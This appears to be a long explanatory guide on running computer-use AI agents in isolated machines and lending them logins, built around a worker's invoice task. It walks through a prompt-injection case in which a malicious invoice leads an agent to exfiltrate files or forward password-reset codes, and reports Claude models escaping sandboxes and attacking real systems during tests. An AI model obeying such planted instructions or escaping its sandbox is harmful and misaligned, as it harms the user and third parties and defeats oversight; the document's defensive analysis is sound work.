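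Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced several additions in November. The most useful is a preview that lets agents use old applications on a company's own servers.

The agent needs both a network route to the server and permission to use it. The company sends traffic for chosen applications through a connector in its own data centre. Entra then gives the agent a ticket that lists its groups, and the server checks those groups against its existing access control lists. Marcussen's example is a file share full of contracts. If Maria's employer kept its invoices on the same server, an administrator could put the agent in a group that can read the invoices but not the contracts.

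This makes the Cloud PC less isolated. A reset cleans the Cloud PC but can't restore a file the agent deleted from the company's server, so the permissions on that server matter more.

Microsoft is also testing persistent Cloud PCs in a private preview. These suit long-running work because the agent doesn't have to start each task on a clean machine. But malware and poisoned notes can also survive between tasks.

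The other additions concern building and paying for agents. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can already use the Cloud PCs, and Microsoft's Foundry platform will get a simpler setup in preview early next year. Companies can also pay with Copilot Credits, Microsoft's shared currency for AI services. If no spending policy covers the agent, the check-out fails, and Marcussen warns that this looks like a broken agent. After switching a pool to credits, a company can't move it back to its old billing plan.

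All this suits an office with an IT department, but Maria can't easily set it up at home because it needs Intune, Agent 365 and an administrator to manage the pool.

### Hosted browsers and desktops

Developers can also rent a browser or a desktop from a smaller company. OpenAI lists Browserbase and Browser Use for browsers, and Daytona and E2B for desktops. It hosts browsers itself for developers who use its Agents API.

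In OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026), the agent loop runs on the developer's side, and a remote Linux desktop takes the screenshots and carries out the clicks. The developer's files stay off the remote machine unless the program uploads them.

A hosted browser is enough for the two supplier websites in the invoice task. It can't run Maria's desktop spreadsheet program, so she would need an online spreadsheet or a hosted desktop for that step.

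If the developer's program crashes halfway through, the remote browser may keep running, possibly while signed in to a supplier's site. OpenAI tells developers to set a time limit, close the session even when the task fails, and check the provider's dashboard if it doesn't close. Maria's invoices also pass through one more company, the browser provider, which has its own data policy.

### A spare computer at home

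An old laptop can do the same job. If the agent follows a hidden instruction there, it can't use a flaw in the main PC's kernel or hypervisor to reach Maria's files, because the two computers share neither. The agent can also use programs that don't work well in a VM.

Maria could easily undo the separation during setup. If she signs in to the laptop with her usual Microsoft or Apple account, the laptop may download her documents and saved passwords. She should create a new local account and leave file and browser syncing off.

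Both computers also normally share the home network. An agent on the laptop may be able to reach shared folders on her main PC, a backup drive or the router's settings page. Connecting the laptop to the router's guest Wi-Fi usually prevents this. Cowork's cloud sandbox can't reach her home network.

Maria could use Anthropic's Dispatch to send tasks to the laptop from her phone. The laptop has to stay awake with the Claude app open, according to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, and only some subscribers have access so far. If she uses the same Claude account on both machines, any connectors linked to that account may also be available to the agent.

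A spare laptop also doesn't reset itself. Malware that gets onto it in May will still be there in June unless Maria restores a clean image, and most people won't do that every month.

### Flaws and misconfigured machines

Hypervisors are large programs, and researchers find flaws in them that let a guest reach its host. Escaping this way is harder than stealing a file from a shared folder, so most attackers will try the folder first. Anthropic says that the hypervisors and other established tools in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was the proxy it built itself.

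The model may also look for a way out even when no attacker is directing it. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, but they are better at finding ways out that nobody thought to block.

If a virtual machine's network access is misconfigured, an agent can reach outside systems without escaping the machine. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

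Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. In October, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding more unintended actions on real websites, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

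These cases show that an AI company with security specialists can wrongly believe a machine is offline. Maria could make the same mistake with one wrong setting in her VM software. The models were carrying out hacking exercises, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often an office agent would attack anyone.

She should test the boundary before she trusts it. She can try to open a website she meant to block and a folder on her own PC from inside the guest. The test takes a minute, and she should repeat it after changing any settings or updating the VM software.

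Good software also limits the damage from a missing setting. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a lighter tool for confining Claude Code, blocks the network if it finds no settings file and won't start if the file is invalid. But Anthropic warns that a normal start doesn't prove the user's settings have loaded.

### What a separate machine costs

A VM has to start a complete operating system before the agent can work. Anthropic compares this with the time a container needs to start and with the low delay of Claude Code's built-in sandbox, but gives no measurements. The wait hardly matters for a monthly chore, but it would be annoying if an agent started a new machine for every short command.

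Memory is a bigger problem on an ordinary laptop. A full Windows 11 guest needs at least 4 GB of memory and 64 GB of storage for itself. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, that leaves at most 4 GB for the host and Maria's own work. A small Linux guest like Cowork's needs less, but it can't run most Windows programs without extra software.

Local VMs can also fail because of ordinary system settings. Cowork's VM download on Windows can stop with an error if Windows saves new content to a second drive. Anthropic tells users to change the storage setting and reinstall, a fix that an office worker is unlikely to guess.

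Renting a machine avoids most of this work but costs money. Microsoft charges for Windows 365 for Agents by usage, and OpenAI notes that a hosted environment may cost extra on top of the model. The model provider also charges for every screenshot as image input, so a slow task with hundreds of screenshots costs more wherever it runs.

### The invoice task in a virtual machine

Suppose a developer sets up a Windows VM for Maria with a spreadsheet program and a PDF reader. The VM has no network connection. The agent's control program runs outside the VM, sending in clicks and taking screenshots, much as in OpenAI's container example. The agent has no other tools.

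Maria downloads the invoices from the supplier websites and her mailbox herself, because signing in inside the VM would put her logins there. She copies the invoices and the spreadsheet into the VM and takes a snapshot of it. The agent enters the totals on the VM's desktop while she answers her email on her own desktop.

The agent then opens the malicious invoice. Suppose it follows the instructions in it. It looks for other files but finds only the invoices and the spreadsheet. It can't open C:\Invoices on Maria's real PC or query her accounting database, though an agent running under a separate account on that PC might be able to reach both. It also can't upload anything, because the virtual machine is offline.

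The company that runs the model still sees the screenshots. If the developer had also given the control program a web or email tool, the hidden line could make the agent use that tool to send out what it had read. The VM wouldn't block the request, because it would come from outside the guest.

The agent can still falsify the spreadsheet, as it could under an agent account, so Maria copies the finished file out and checks it against the invoices before emailing it to her accountant. She uses a file format that can't contain macros (small programs inside a document), so that nothing in the spreadsheet can run on her own desktop. Then she returns the VM to its snapshot.

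If she has no developer, she could use Cowork in Anthropic's cloud. She connects one folder that contains only the invoices and a copy of the spreadsheet, and Claude fills in the totals with code instead of mouse clicks. If Claude obeys the hidden line, it can read that folder but not her passport scan, and the sandbox's proxy blocks uploads to unapproved sites.

For this to work, Maria has to keep her mail connector, browser access and computer use switched off for the task. Turning on the connector would let Claude collect the invoices from her mailbox, but it would also let Claude read her other messages. If she lets Claude open the spreadsheet through computer use, Claude works on her own desktop and can open any file that the spreadsheet program can.

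## What work is lost when the agent lacks the user's logins?

In the invoice task, an agent with its own account or machine could fill in the spreadsheet, but Maria had to fetch the invoices and send the email herself, partly because the agent lacked her passwords. Websites and employers also check for things tied to her PC, her Windows account or her network, and an agent can fail those checks even with the right password.

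### What ties a login to a person or a device

Maria's cookies and saved passwords are in her Windows profile, so a browser running under another account starts without them. If she syncs her passwords through a Google or Microsoft account, she can sign in to it on another machine to get them, but the agent then gets all of them at once.

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The site keeps the public key. At each login it sends a random challenge, and Maria's device signs it with the private key, usually after she gives a fingerprint or PIN. A passkey she creates with Windows Hello belongs to her Windows account on that PC. Other passkeys sync through a password manager or stay on her phone. A hardware key is a USB stick that signs the challenge itself, and somebody normally has to touch it, which an agent working through the screen can't do.

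Employers often check the device as well. A company that uses Entra can refuse a sign-in unless the PC is enrolled in Intune and meets the company's rules, such as disk encryption. Windows normally proves this with a Primary Refresh Token, which Entra issues to one user on one registered device.

Some programs install in the user's profile, and many licences belong to a signed-in account or a particular PC. A new account also lacks personal settings, such as Maria's templates and the "N:" drive that connects to her office's file server. OpenAI gave Codex's accounts access to the user's profile for a similar reason.

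The last item is the network address of Maria's home or office connection, which every website she visits receives. Some company systems accept connections only from the office network, and many public sites apply fewer checks to a home address than to one in a data centre.

### What survives in each arrangement

The table assumes that nobody has signed the agent in or copied anything across.

| What the agent may need | Agent account on the same PC | Local VM | Cloud machine |
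|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's cookies | No | No | No |
| Her saved passwords | No | No | No |
| Passkeys stored in her Windows account | No | No | No |
| Her USB security key | Yes, if she is there to touch it | Only if the VM software passes it through | Only if the remote connection supports it |
| Proof that the device is managed | Not at first | No, unless the employer enrols the VM | Only if the employer manages the machine |
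| Programs installed for all users | Yes | No | No |
| Programs installed or licensed for her alone | No | No | No |
| Her personal files and settings | No | No | No |
| Her home or office network address | Yes | Usually | No |

Even on the same PC, an agent account fails the device check at first because the Primary Refresh Token belongs to Maria's sign-in. The agent would need its own work account. In Windows 365 for Agents, each agent has one, and Marcussen explains that its session also gets a Primary Refresh Token. A cloud machine that the employer manages can therefore pass a check that a VM on Maria's own laptop would fail.

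A local VM usually keeps Maria's network address because the VM software sends the guest's traffic through the host's connection. To use a phone passkey on another computer, she scans a code on its screen, and the phone then checks over Bluetooth that the computer is nearby, so this method doesn't work with a machine in a data centre.

### Why a copied cookie may stop working

Copying Maria's whole browser profile into the VM looks like an easy way to keep her logins. Thieves use the same method when their malware copies cookies from a victim's PC.

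Chrome's defence is called Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). As Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, explains, it works like this:

1. When Maria signs in, Chrome creates a pair of keys. It stores the private key in secure hardware if the PC has any, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip.
2. The site gives Chrome a cookie that is valid for only a short time.
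3. When the cookie expires, Chrome proves that it still has the private key and gets a new one.

A copied cookie works in the VM until it expires. The VM can't renew it because the private key needed for renewal can't leave the PC's chip, according to Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026). An agent account on the same PC uses the same chip, but its copy of Chrome didn't create the key, so Maria's copied cookie may fail there too.

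DBSC protects only sites that have adopted it, including Google's. In May 2026 Google made it the default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, and neither users nor administrators can turn it off, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). If Maria's mail is in Gmail, copying her cookie is therefore a poor way to give an agent access to her mailbox. On a site without DBSC, the copied cookie may keep working unless the site detects a new IP address or browser and requires the password again.

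None of this hinders an agent that clicks in Maria's own browser, because Chrome has the key there and renews the cookie regardless of who controls the mouse.

### Why sites block data-centre addresses

Scraping, fake sign-ups and password guessing are cheap to run from rented servers in data centres, while ordinary customers mostly connect from homes, offices and phones. A site that blocks data-centre addresses therefore stops a lot of abuse and loses few customers. Sites can also use clues other than the address. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, combines known browser fingerprints, JavaScript checks and machine learning into a score for how likely a request is to be automated, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026).

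In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six web agents and several older tools to test sites with different bot checks. Agents on the researchers' own computers used the local address, which had a good reputation. A reputation service labelled the addresses of ChatGPT's cloud agent as hosting in 88% of cases. Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode let through even simple download tools whose requests identified them. After checking their logs, the researchers concluded that it blocked only known data-centre traffic and that the tools got through because they used university addresses.

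The best evidence on IP addresses comes from tests of an agent called Browser Use. With the same Claude model, it passed the same checks on a local computer as in its normal cloud service, which sends most of its traffic through home connections. Its cloud "stealth" mode is meant to avoid detection, but 98% of the addresses it used were classified as belonging to hosting providers. In that mode, the agent failed two checks that the normal service had passed, one from Google and one from Cloudflare. Moving to the cloud therefore caused no additional failures until the addresses changed, although stealth mode may have changed other things as well.

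Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Landing Page*, found no such benefit. They ran two agents with and without a paid service that routes traffic through home connections, and the service slightly increased the share of pages that refused them, by 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points. The two findings may be compatible, because their ordinary connection may already have had a good reputation, and other customers of the service can give its addresses a bad one by running bots. A rented home connection is therefore not a reliable substitute for Maria's own.

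### Which tasks lose the most

| Task | What it needs from Maria | What an isolated agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public web research | Usually nothing | Nearly all of it |
| Testing software | A copy of the program and some test accounts | Nearly all of it |
| Editing copied files | The files | Everything except fetching and returning them |
| Shopping | An account, a delivery address and a card, sometimes approval from her bank | Compare products and perhaps fill a basket |
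| Email | Her mailbox | Draft text for her to paste |
| Banking | A login, a second factor and often a device the bank recognises | Analyse statements she has downloaded |
| Internal company systems | A work account, a managed device and a route into the network | Very little, unless the employer sets up access |

A clean machine suits software testing better than programming. Testers often want one because leftover settings can hide a fault. A programmer's agent may need the tools and half-finished work already on the programmer's PC, which is why Wiesen decided against running Codex on a throwaway desktop.

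Internal systems are the hardest case. Marcussen says every organisation he works with has at least one system that will never get an API, an interface that lets programs exchange data directly. Computer-use agents are most valuable for software like this, but an isolated agent can't reach it. Microsoft's new preview can connect a Cloud PC to such a system, though the employer needs licences and settings across three products.

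### How often sites turn agents away

An agent without the user's logins seems to lose little when doing research on public web pages. Sakib and colleagues sent automated browsers to 2,000 popular sites without logging in. Depending on the setup, between 5.3% and 8.1% of the home pages refused the visit, and 86% of the sites refused none of the eight setups. On home pages that both people and agents visited, the refusal rate was 3.0% for the study's 26 human participants and 3.5% for the agents.

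*WebHarbor* (2026) reports a much worse figure. In its trial of Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on public websites, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks. This figure counts whole tasks, and one refusal can end a task that needs many pages. The software that controls the browser probably matters too. In Sakib and colleagues' study, sites refused 0.2% of a standard automation tool's visits to home pages but 10.4% of its visits to the next five pages. Most of that increase disappeared with a version of the tool designed to be harder to detect. The two AI agents, which didn't control the browser through the tool, showed no increase.

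Agents do worse on tasks that change something on a website. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 153 everyday jobs on 144 live sites, such as ordering food or applying for a flat. Each agent worked in an isolated container with a fresh browser profile, which is close to Maria's VM setup. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the jobs.

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of its failures. Eight involved a bot check, and in five the agent got stuck at a login or sign-up page. Most of the others had nothing to do with access. In seven of them, the agent did nearly everything but never clicked the final button. Better models should fix that kind of failure, and newer models have since replaced all the ones in the study. But a better model still can't receive a code on Maria's phone, and some tasks in *ClawBench* stopped at a one-time code, an email confirmation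 or a request for billing details.

Human testers completed all 153 tasks in the same recording environment, so the work could be done from a fresh profile by someone able to create accounts and get past the checks. The test excluded tasks that required a phone code or an identity document, so it understates how often a real user's task would require one.

The model GLM-5 was asked to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow, which showed it a "Press & Hold" test to block bots. It recognised the test but couldn't get past it, so it moved to a different property site, but didn't apply for a flat there either. An agent without access may start doing work that nobody asked for, so Maria should tell it to stop when it reaches a login page.

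Older studies found the same obstacles. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) lists CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to separate people from programs, among three consistent causes of failure on user-submitted tasks. Skyvern's *Web Bench* reports much lower success on tasks such as logging in and filling out forms than on reading tasks, and says Google's login sometimes detected that the visitor was a bot. Skyvern sells a browser agent that came first on the harder tasks, so its rankings deserve some caution.

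### How often users have to take over

There seems to be no published estimate of how much work is lost when an agent lacks the user's logins. *Web Bench* tested OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, with a person helping it. Operator completed about 80% of reading tasks, roughly the same as the best agent without help, according to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 talk about the benchmark. Human help evidently adds little on tasks that only involve reading public pages.

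*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) mentions that two consumer browsers with built-in agents, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, occasionally stopped to ask for help. The researchers gave none and told them to continue, so the test measured how the agents performed on their own. The paper doesn't report the number of interruptions, which Maria would want to know before leaving her desk.

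Keeping the agent signed in took preparation in the same study, whose tasks used Google accounts. The researchers captured a new signed-in state before every task to avoid bot detection and gave the agent instructions for signing in again if the session expired.

### Why benchmark scores leave this out

OSWorld, a widely used test of computer-use agents, has 369 tasks that run in a VM. The agent starts each task with the necessary programs installed and files in place. A high score therefore shows that an agent can operate the programs it is given, but not how much of a user's work it could do on a machine without access to the user's mailbox.

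Web benchmarks remove the problem in other ways. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), each task begins in a browser already signed in to an account full of realistic data. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) dropped 12 live-web tasks because their sites blocked automated access or didn't load. Both choices make sense for comparing models, since every model would score zero on a blocked site. But they mean an agent's benchmark score is closer to what it could do with Maria's logins than to what it could do in isolation.

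Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the same agent doing the same tasks on the same live sites, once in a user's signed-in browser and once on a clean machine. *WebHarbor* comes closest. It ran four small models twice on 226 tasks from WebArena, an older set of self-hosted websites. In one run the test software signed the models in automatically, and in the other they had to log in themselves with a username and password given in the task description.

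| Model | Signed in automatically | Had to log in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| OpenWebRL-4B-SFT | 26.1% | 21.2% |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 20.4% | 16.8% |
| WebHarbor-4B | 28.8% | 26.1% |

The models completed between a tenth and a fifth fewer tasks when they had to log in. The results are noisy, since WebHarbor-4B did better on three of the five sites when it had to log in. They also measure only the difficulty of entering a password on a website that makes logging in easy. An agent with no password would fail every task that needs an account.

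Typing the password is probably no longer the hard part for the best models. Using the graphical interface, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 87% of the tests on *WebHarbor*'s replica websites, or 95% when scored by a more lenient AI judge. Nearly a third of the tasks in the full collection require a login. No outside company is trying to keep bots off the replicas, so the remaining obstacles for a strong model are permission to use the account and the checks on live sites.

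### Is an isolated agent worth using?

Isolation can greatly reduce the time an agent saves. Suppose the invoice task takes Maria an hour each month, with 25 minutes to collect the invoices, 25 to enter the totals, and 10 to check the spreadsheet and send it. (These times are invented.) An agent with all her logins could save her 50 minutes. An isolated agent can take over only the data entry, and if copying files in and out takes her 10 minutes, she saves 15. She may reasonably decide that this isn't worth setting up a VM.

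Using a separate account or virtual machine is less of a drawback for tasks that run for hours unattended, such as testing a program or comparing 200 public product pages. These tasks need nothing from the user's accounts, and ten minutes of preparation is little compared with hours of work.

It also assumes that Maria must choose between giving the agent all her logins and giving it none. The invoice task needs only three, for two supplier websites and her mailbox. If she spends 15 of the 25 minutes of collecting on the supplier websites, giving the agent those two logins would double her saving to half an hour. An agent that followed a hidden instruction could then misuse her supplier accounts, perhaps by placing an order, but it still couldn't open her bank account or her passport scan.

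Maria's mailbox login is much riskier to share than the supplier logins. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read her messages may be able to get into accounts she never shared with it. The same is true of a Google or Microsoft account that she uses to sign in to other sites. Maria might therefore give the agent the two supplier logins and keep collecting the emailed invoices herself, which takes her ten minutes a month.

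## How can an agent be lent a login without getting everything?

If Maria lends an agent her login for a supplier's website, the agent can normally do everything her account allows. A stranger who hijacks the agent with a hidden instruction can then do the same. Some ways of lending a login limit what the agent can do, while others only protect the password.

| Method | What the agent gets | Name in the service's records |
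|---|---|---|
| Maria signs in by hand | One signed-in website | Maria |
| She copies in a browser profile or cookies | Every signed-in website in the copy | Maria |
| A password manager fills in the login | One signed-in website | Maria |
| A connector uses an access token | Certain functions, such as reading mail | Usually Maria, along with the app's name |
| The agent has its own account | Whatever people share with that account | The agent |

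### Signing in by hand

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps its own cookies. It originally refused all logins, according to Notebookcheck, but OpenAI changed this in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how signing in works now:

1. ChatGPT reaches a login page and pauses.
2. A separate model checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing.
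3. Maria checks the web address and types her username and password into a secure form, plus a security code if the site requires one.
4. The form sends them straight to the remote browser. ChatGPT's model doesn't see the username or password, and ChatGPT doesn't store them.
5. ChatGPT continues the task as Maria.

A hijacked agent could then download her invoices, place an order or change her delivery address. ChatGPT should ask her before making a payment or a booking. OpenAI's always-on assistants, called dots, use the cloud browser and leave password changes and money transfers to the user, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). These limits depend on OpenAI's software working as intended, because the supplier's website wouldn't block actions that Maria is allowed to take herself.

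The browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires. If ChatGPT opens an invoice with hidden instructions next week, it could therefore be hijacked into misusing a login that Maria typed today. She can sign the browser out by clearing the site's cookies in ChatGPT's settings. But if a hijacked agent has already copied a cookie to another computer, that copy may still work. To cancel it, she needs the website's "sign out of all devices" option, if there is one.

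Maria can also sign in by hand inside her own virtual machine. She should do it straight after restoring a clean snapshot, before the agent opens any files, because malware in the VM could record what she types.

### Copying a browser profile or cookies

Maria could instead close her browser, copy its profile folder into the VM and open the same browser there. She doesn't have to type passwords for sites where the copied cookies still work. Device-bound logins and cookie encryption will stop some of the cookies from working.

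This is the riskiest of the five methods. A whole profile can include Maria's logins for her bank, her mailbox and every shop she uses, so a hidden instruction in one supplier's invoice could affect all of those accounts. A hijacked agent can also send the cookies to a stranger, because they are ordinary data inside the VM. Deleting the VM doesn't cancel the stranger's copies, so Maria would have to sign out of every site separately, and she may not remember them all.

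If she has to copy something, she can create a new browser profile, sign in to one supplier's website and copy only that profile.

An agent can also work in the user's own browser without copying any cookies. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's Work mode can act in the user's open Chrome tabs, while its Chat mode can only read them. Maria's cookies stay on her PC, so she has no copies to cancel later. But a hijacked agent in Work mode could still send messages as her.

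### Letting a password manager fill in the login

The password manager company 1Password launched 1Password for Agents on 22 October. It fills in a login without showing the agent the password. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are among the partners, but several integrations were still "coming soon" at launch, according to *Introducing 1Password for AI Agents* (1Password, 2026). OpenAI's dots got their 1Password integration on 2 December. They can also use ChatGPT's own password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

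The version for Claude, which came out in July, works like this according to 1Password:

1. The user pairs Claude's desktop app with 1Password once. 1Password checks the app's digital signature to confirm that Anthropic published it.
2. When Claude reaches a login page, it asks 1Password for a login and can add a short reason.
3. 1Password's own app shows the request, and the user chooses a login or refuses.
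4. The app sends the login in encrypted form to 1Password's browser extension.
5. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the form and submits it.
6. If the login fails, the extension clears the form before Claude looks at the page again.

The extension fills in a login only on a page that matches the website saved with it, so it won't fill one in on a fake supplier website. It also hides its buttons while Claude controls the tab, to keep Claude from clicking them and filling in a login the user hasn't approved.

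The user has to approve every request, so an agent that needs a new login at 3 a.m. must wait until morning. *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* adds that 1Password can't yet fill in passkeys for agents. 1Password describes the Claude version only for Macs, so Maria can't count on it for her Windows PC.

Approval also protects Maria only if she notices a bad request. A hijacked agent could ask for her mailbox login and give "find a missing invoice" as the reason. 1Password treats the reason as an unverified claim, but Maria may well believe it, especially if she has approved ten sensible requests that week.

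1Password acknowledges that an attacker who can run programs under the user's account could interfere with these protections. A hijacked agent that runs commands as Maria has that access, so the password manager protects her better if the agent runs on another machine. For example, 1Password can fill in logins in a remote browser from Browserbase, and the user approves each one on their own computer.

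### A hidden password still opens the whole account

Hiding a password from the agent stops the agent from leaking it but doesn't limit what the agent can do after signing in. 1Password lists the agent's behaviour on the website among its "accepted risks" and leaves it to the agent maker's safeguards.

1Password's time limits apply only to the browser extension's copy of a login, which the extension discards when the task ends or the browser closes, and after nine hours at the latest. If a supplier's website keeps its customers signed in for 30 days, the agent can stay signed in that long too. Disconnecting 1Password from Claude stops 1Password from filling in more logins, but it doesn't sign Claude out of websites, so Maria has to do that herself.

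Hiding the password is still worthwhile. An attacker who never gets it can't use it next year or try it on her other accounts, and the password can't turn up in a chat history.

It helps much less with a mailbox, because mailboxes receive password-reset emails. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's guide to a product it has since withdrawn, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to find a restaurant using their calendar and recent emails. The agent then encounters a malicious comment on a web page, with instructions to fetch a password-reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's website.

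Whether the agent can see a secret and how much that secret allows are separate choices:

| | Full access to the account | Limited access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can see the secret | A password Maria pastes into the chat | A read-only access token stored in the VM |
| The agent can't see the secret | A login that 1Password fills in | A read-only access token that a connector keeps outside the VM |

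The token in the top right could leak, but a thief could only use it to read mail. A hijacked agent can use the whole account through the login in the bottom left, even though that login won't leak. If Maria can have only one of these protections for her mailbox, she should choose limited access.

1Password has argued that authority should be checked every time someone uses a credential, not just at login, according to ITPro's *AI agents are creating new identity security risks*. Its own product can check authority only at login, because 1Password doesn't run the websites. After that, the supplier's website accepts each click without approval from Maria or 1Password.

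### Connectors and access tokens

A connector can limit the agent's access at the service itself. Most large mail providers support this through a standard called OAuth:

1. Maria chooses "Connect" in the agent's app, which opens her mail provider's own login page.
2. She signs in there, so the agent's app never receives her password.
3. The provider lists the permissions that the app wants, such as reading her mail, and she accepts or refuses.
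4. The provider gives the app an access token that covers only those permissions and usually expires soon. The app can often renew it without asking her again.
5. The connector includes the token in every request.

If the token allows only reading, the mail provider refuses requests to send messages. Hidden instructions can't change that, because the provider checks the token regardless of what the model does.

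A hijacked agent can still read and keep everything the token covers, and it can leak that data if it has some other way to send it, such as a browser. If the token is inside the agent's environment, an attacker may be able to copy it and use it until it expires or Maria cancels it.

A broker prevents that theft by keeping the token outside the agent's environment and making the requests itself. Cowork's cloud sessions do this for connectors. Cowork's own revocable session token works only with Anthropic's service, so it can't be used to open Maria's mailbox.

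To revoke a connector, Maria removes it from the list of connected apps in her mail account. She doesn't have to change her password, and her other apps keep working.

Anthropic says companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live data. It also warns that a remote connector's behaviour can change after the user has approved it. Even a connector that works as intended will pass a malicious invoice from Maria's mail to the agent.

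OpenAI recommends a connected app over the cloud browser when both can do the task. That's sensible, but many websites don't offer a connected app. A small supplier is unlikely to have built one for downloading invoices, so Maria will probably need one of the other methods for that supplier's site.

### Giving the agent its own account

Some business websites let a customer invite colleagues and choose what each may do. If a supplier's website has a role that can only view invoices, Maria can create an email address for the agent and invite the agent in that role. A hijacked agent could then download her invoices and keep the copies, but it couldn't place an order. She can remove the agent's account later without changing her own.

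Companies can do this more thoroughly with Microsoft's Entra, as Microsoft explains:

1. The company adds a "blueprint", a template for one kind of agent, such as a sales assistant.
2. The blueprint creates a separate identity for each agent. The company can name a sponsor, the person or group accountable for it.
3. Some systems accept only user accounts. For those, an administrator can allow the blueprint to create an additional user account that belongs to one agent.
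4. The company adds this account to groups and gives it licences, which can include a mailbox and file storage.

Microsoft says the account has no password or passkey and can't hold privileged administrator roles. But it inherits the permissions of its groups, and Entra can add members to some groups automatically. A rule that adds everyone in the finance department to a group, for example, could give an agent access that nobody intended.

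In the November preview, agents on Microsoft's Cloud PCs can use these identities to access a company's older applications. Marcussen points out that the applications don't have to change. That makes the feature practical, but any weaknesses in the old permissions remain. If an accounting program lets every clerk delete records, an agent in the clerks' group can delete them too.

An administrator can remove one agent from a group, delete its user account or disable every agent of the same kind, but someone has to remember to do it. Microsoft (2026) reports that companies had registered more than 50 million agents with its Agent 365 service by November, which it says raises the question of who owns each one.

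1Password offers companies a tool that creates an account for a particular task and deletes it when the work is finished (Mitchell, 2026, *1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents*). 1Password's research found that 40% of developers give agents persistent access to systems. The company has an interest in that figure because it sells the alternative, but forgotten accounts are a familiar problem with human staff too.

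Separate accounts are harder to arrange at home. Most banks and shops expect one customer per account, and Maria may break their terms if she shares access or opens an account for the agent.

### Adding one mailbox login to the virtual machine

Suppose Maria wants the agent in her VM to collect the invoices from her email and prepare the message to her accountant. Until now the VM has been offline, and she has copied the files in herself.

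The simplest way is to open her webmail in the VM, sign in by hand and allow connections only to her mail provider. The agent can then find the invoices, fill in the spreadsheet and email it to the accountant.

If the agent obeys the hidden instruction in the malicious invoice, it still can't open any files on her PC. But it can search years of her messages, find the passport scan she once emailed to a landlord, and send it to a stranger. The email goes through because she has allowed the connection to her mail provider and the provider accepts the message as hers. The attacker can also request a password reset at a shop where she has an account and have the agent forward the code.

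The damage may continue after she restores the VM to its snapshot. Many mail services can forward new messages automatically, and the agent may be able to set up forwarding to the stranger's address. The mail provider stores the forwarding rule, so resetting the VM doesn't remove it.

Alternatively, Maria can create a mail folder called "Invoices" and a rule that moves her suppliers' messages there. A broker on her PC copies the attachments from that folder into the VM, which stays offline. When the agent finishes, the broker saves the spreadsheet and a covering note as a draft in her mailbox. She checks the draft and sends it herself.

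| If the agent obeys the hidden line, can it... | Full mailbox access | One read-only folder and a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Read her other messages? | Yes | No |
| Send files to a stranger? | Yes, from her address | Only if she sends the draft without noticing |
| Forward a password-reset code? | Yes | No |
| Set up automatic forwarding? | Yes, if her mail service allows it | No |
| Change the totals in the spreadsheet? | Yes | Yes |

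The second setup takes her very little extra time each month. In the earlier invented example, both setups save her ten minutes of collecting emailed invoices. Full access also saves her from pressing "Send", but she has to check the spreadsheet either way.

Setting it up is harder because mail providers' permissions don't match what she needs. Gmail's permission to read messages covers the whole mailbox, and its permission to write drafts also allows sending. Microsoft separates drafts from sending, but an app that can create drafts can also change or delete her other messages. The broker therefore needs a token with more access than the agent should have, and must enforce the narrower limits itself. A mistake in the broker could expose the whole mailbox.

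If Maria has no developer to write the broker, she can save the attachments herself and have the agent write the covering note in a text file. She then pastes the note into an email. This takes longer, but the agent needs no access to her mailbox.

### Should the agent be someone else?

Many of these choices depend on whether an agent should be its own principal or an extension of the user. In *1Password for Claude*, Cohen and Culea (2026) ask what identity an agent acts under and what access it should get.

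OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section titled "Dots are an extension of you". Microsoft takes the opposite position for its Cloud PCs, where agents "never reuse or impersonate user credentials". But OpenAI doesn't seem to think one answer fits every agent, since its announcement also offers "specialist dots" for organisations and brings them to Microsoft's Agent 365.

The best argument for giving the agent its own identity on the service is that an agent tricked into misusing its access (a "confused deputy") then has only the permissions people have given it. The service can also record whether Maria or the agent did something, as a Windows log can on a PC, and an administrator can shut the agent out without locking Maria out too.

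The case for an extension is partly practical, since most websites already have an account for Maria and none for her agent, and partly about security. Suppose an office has one finance agent whose account can open everyone's salary records. If Tom asks it what Maria earns, the server allows the request because the agent has permission, although it would have refused Tom. An agent acting as Tom couldn't open her record.

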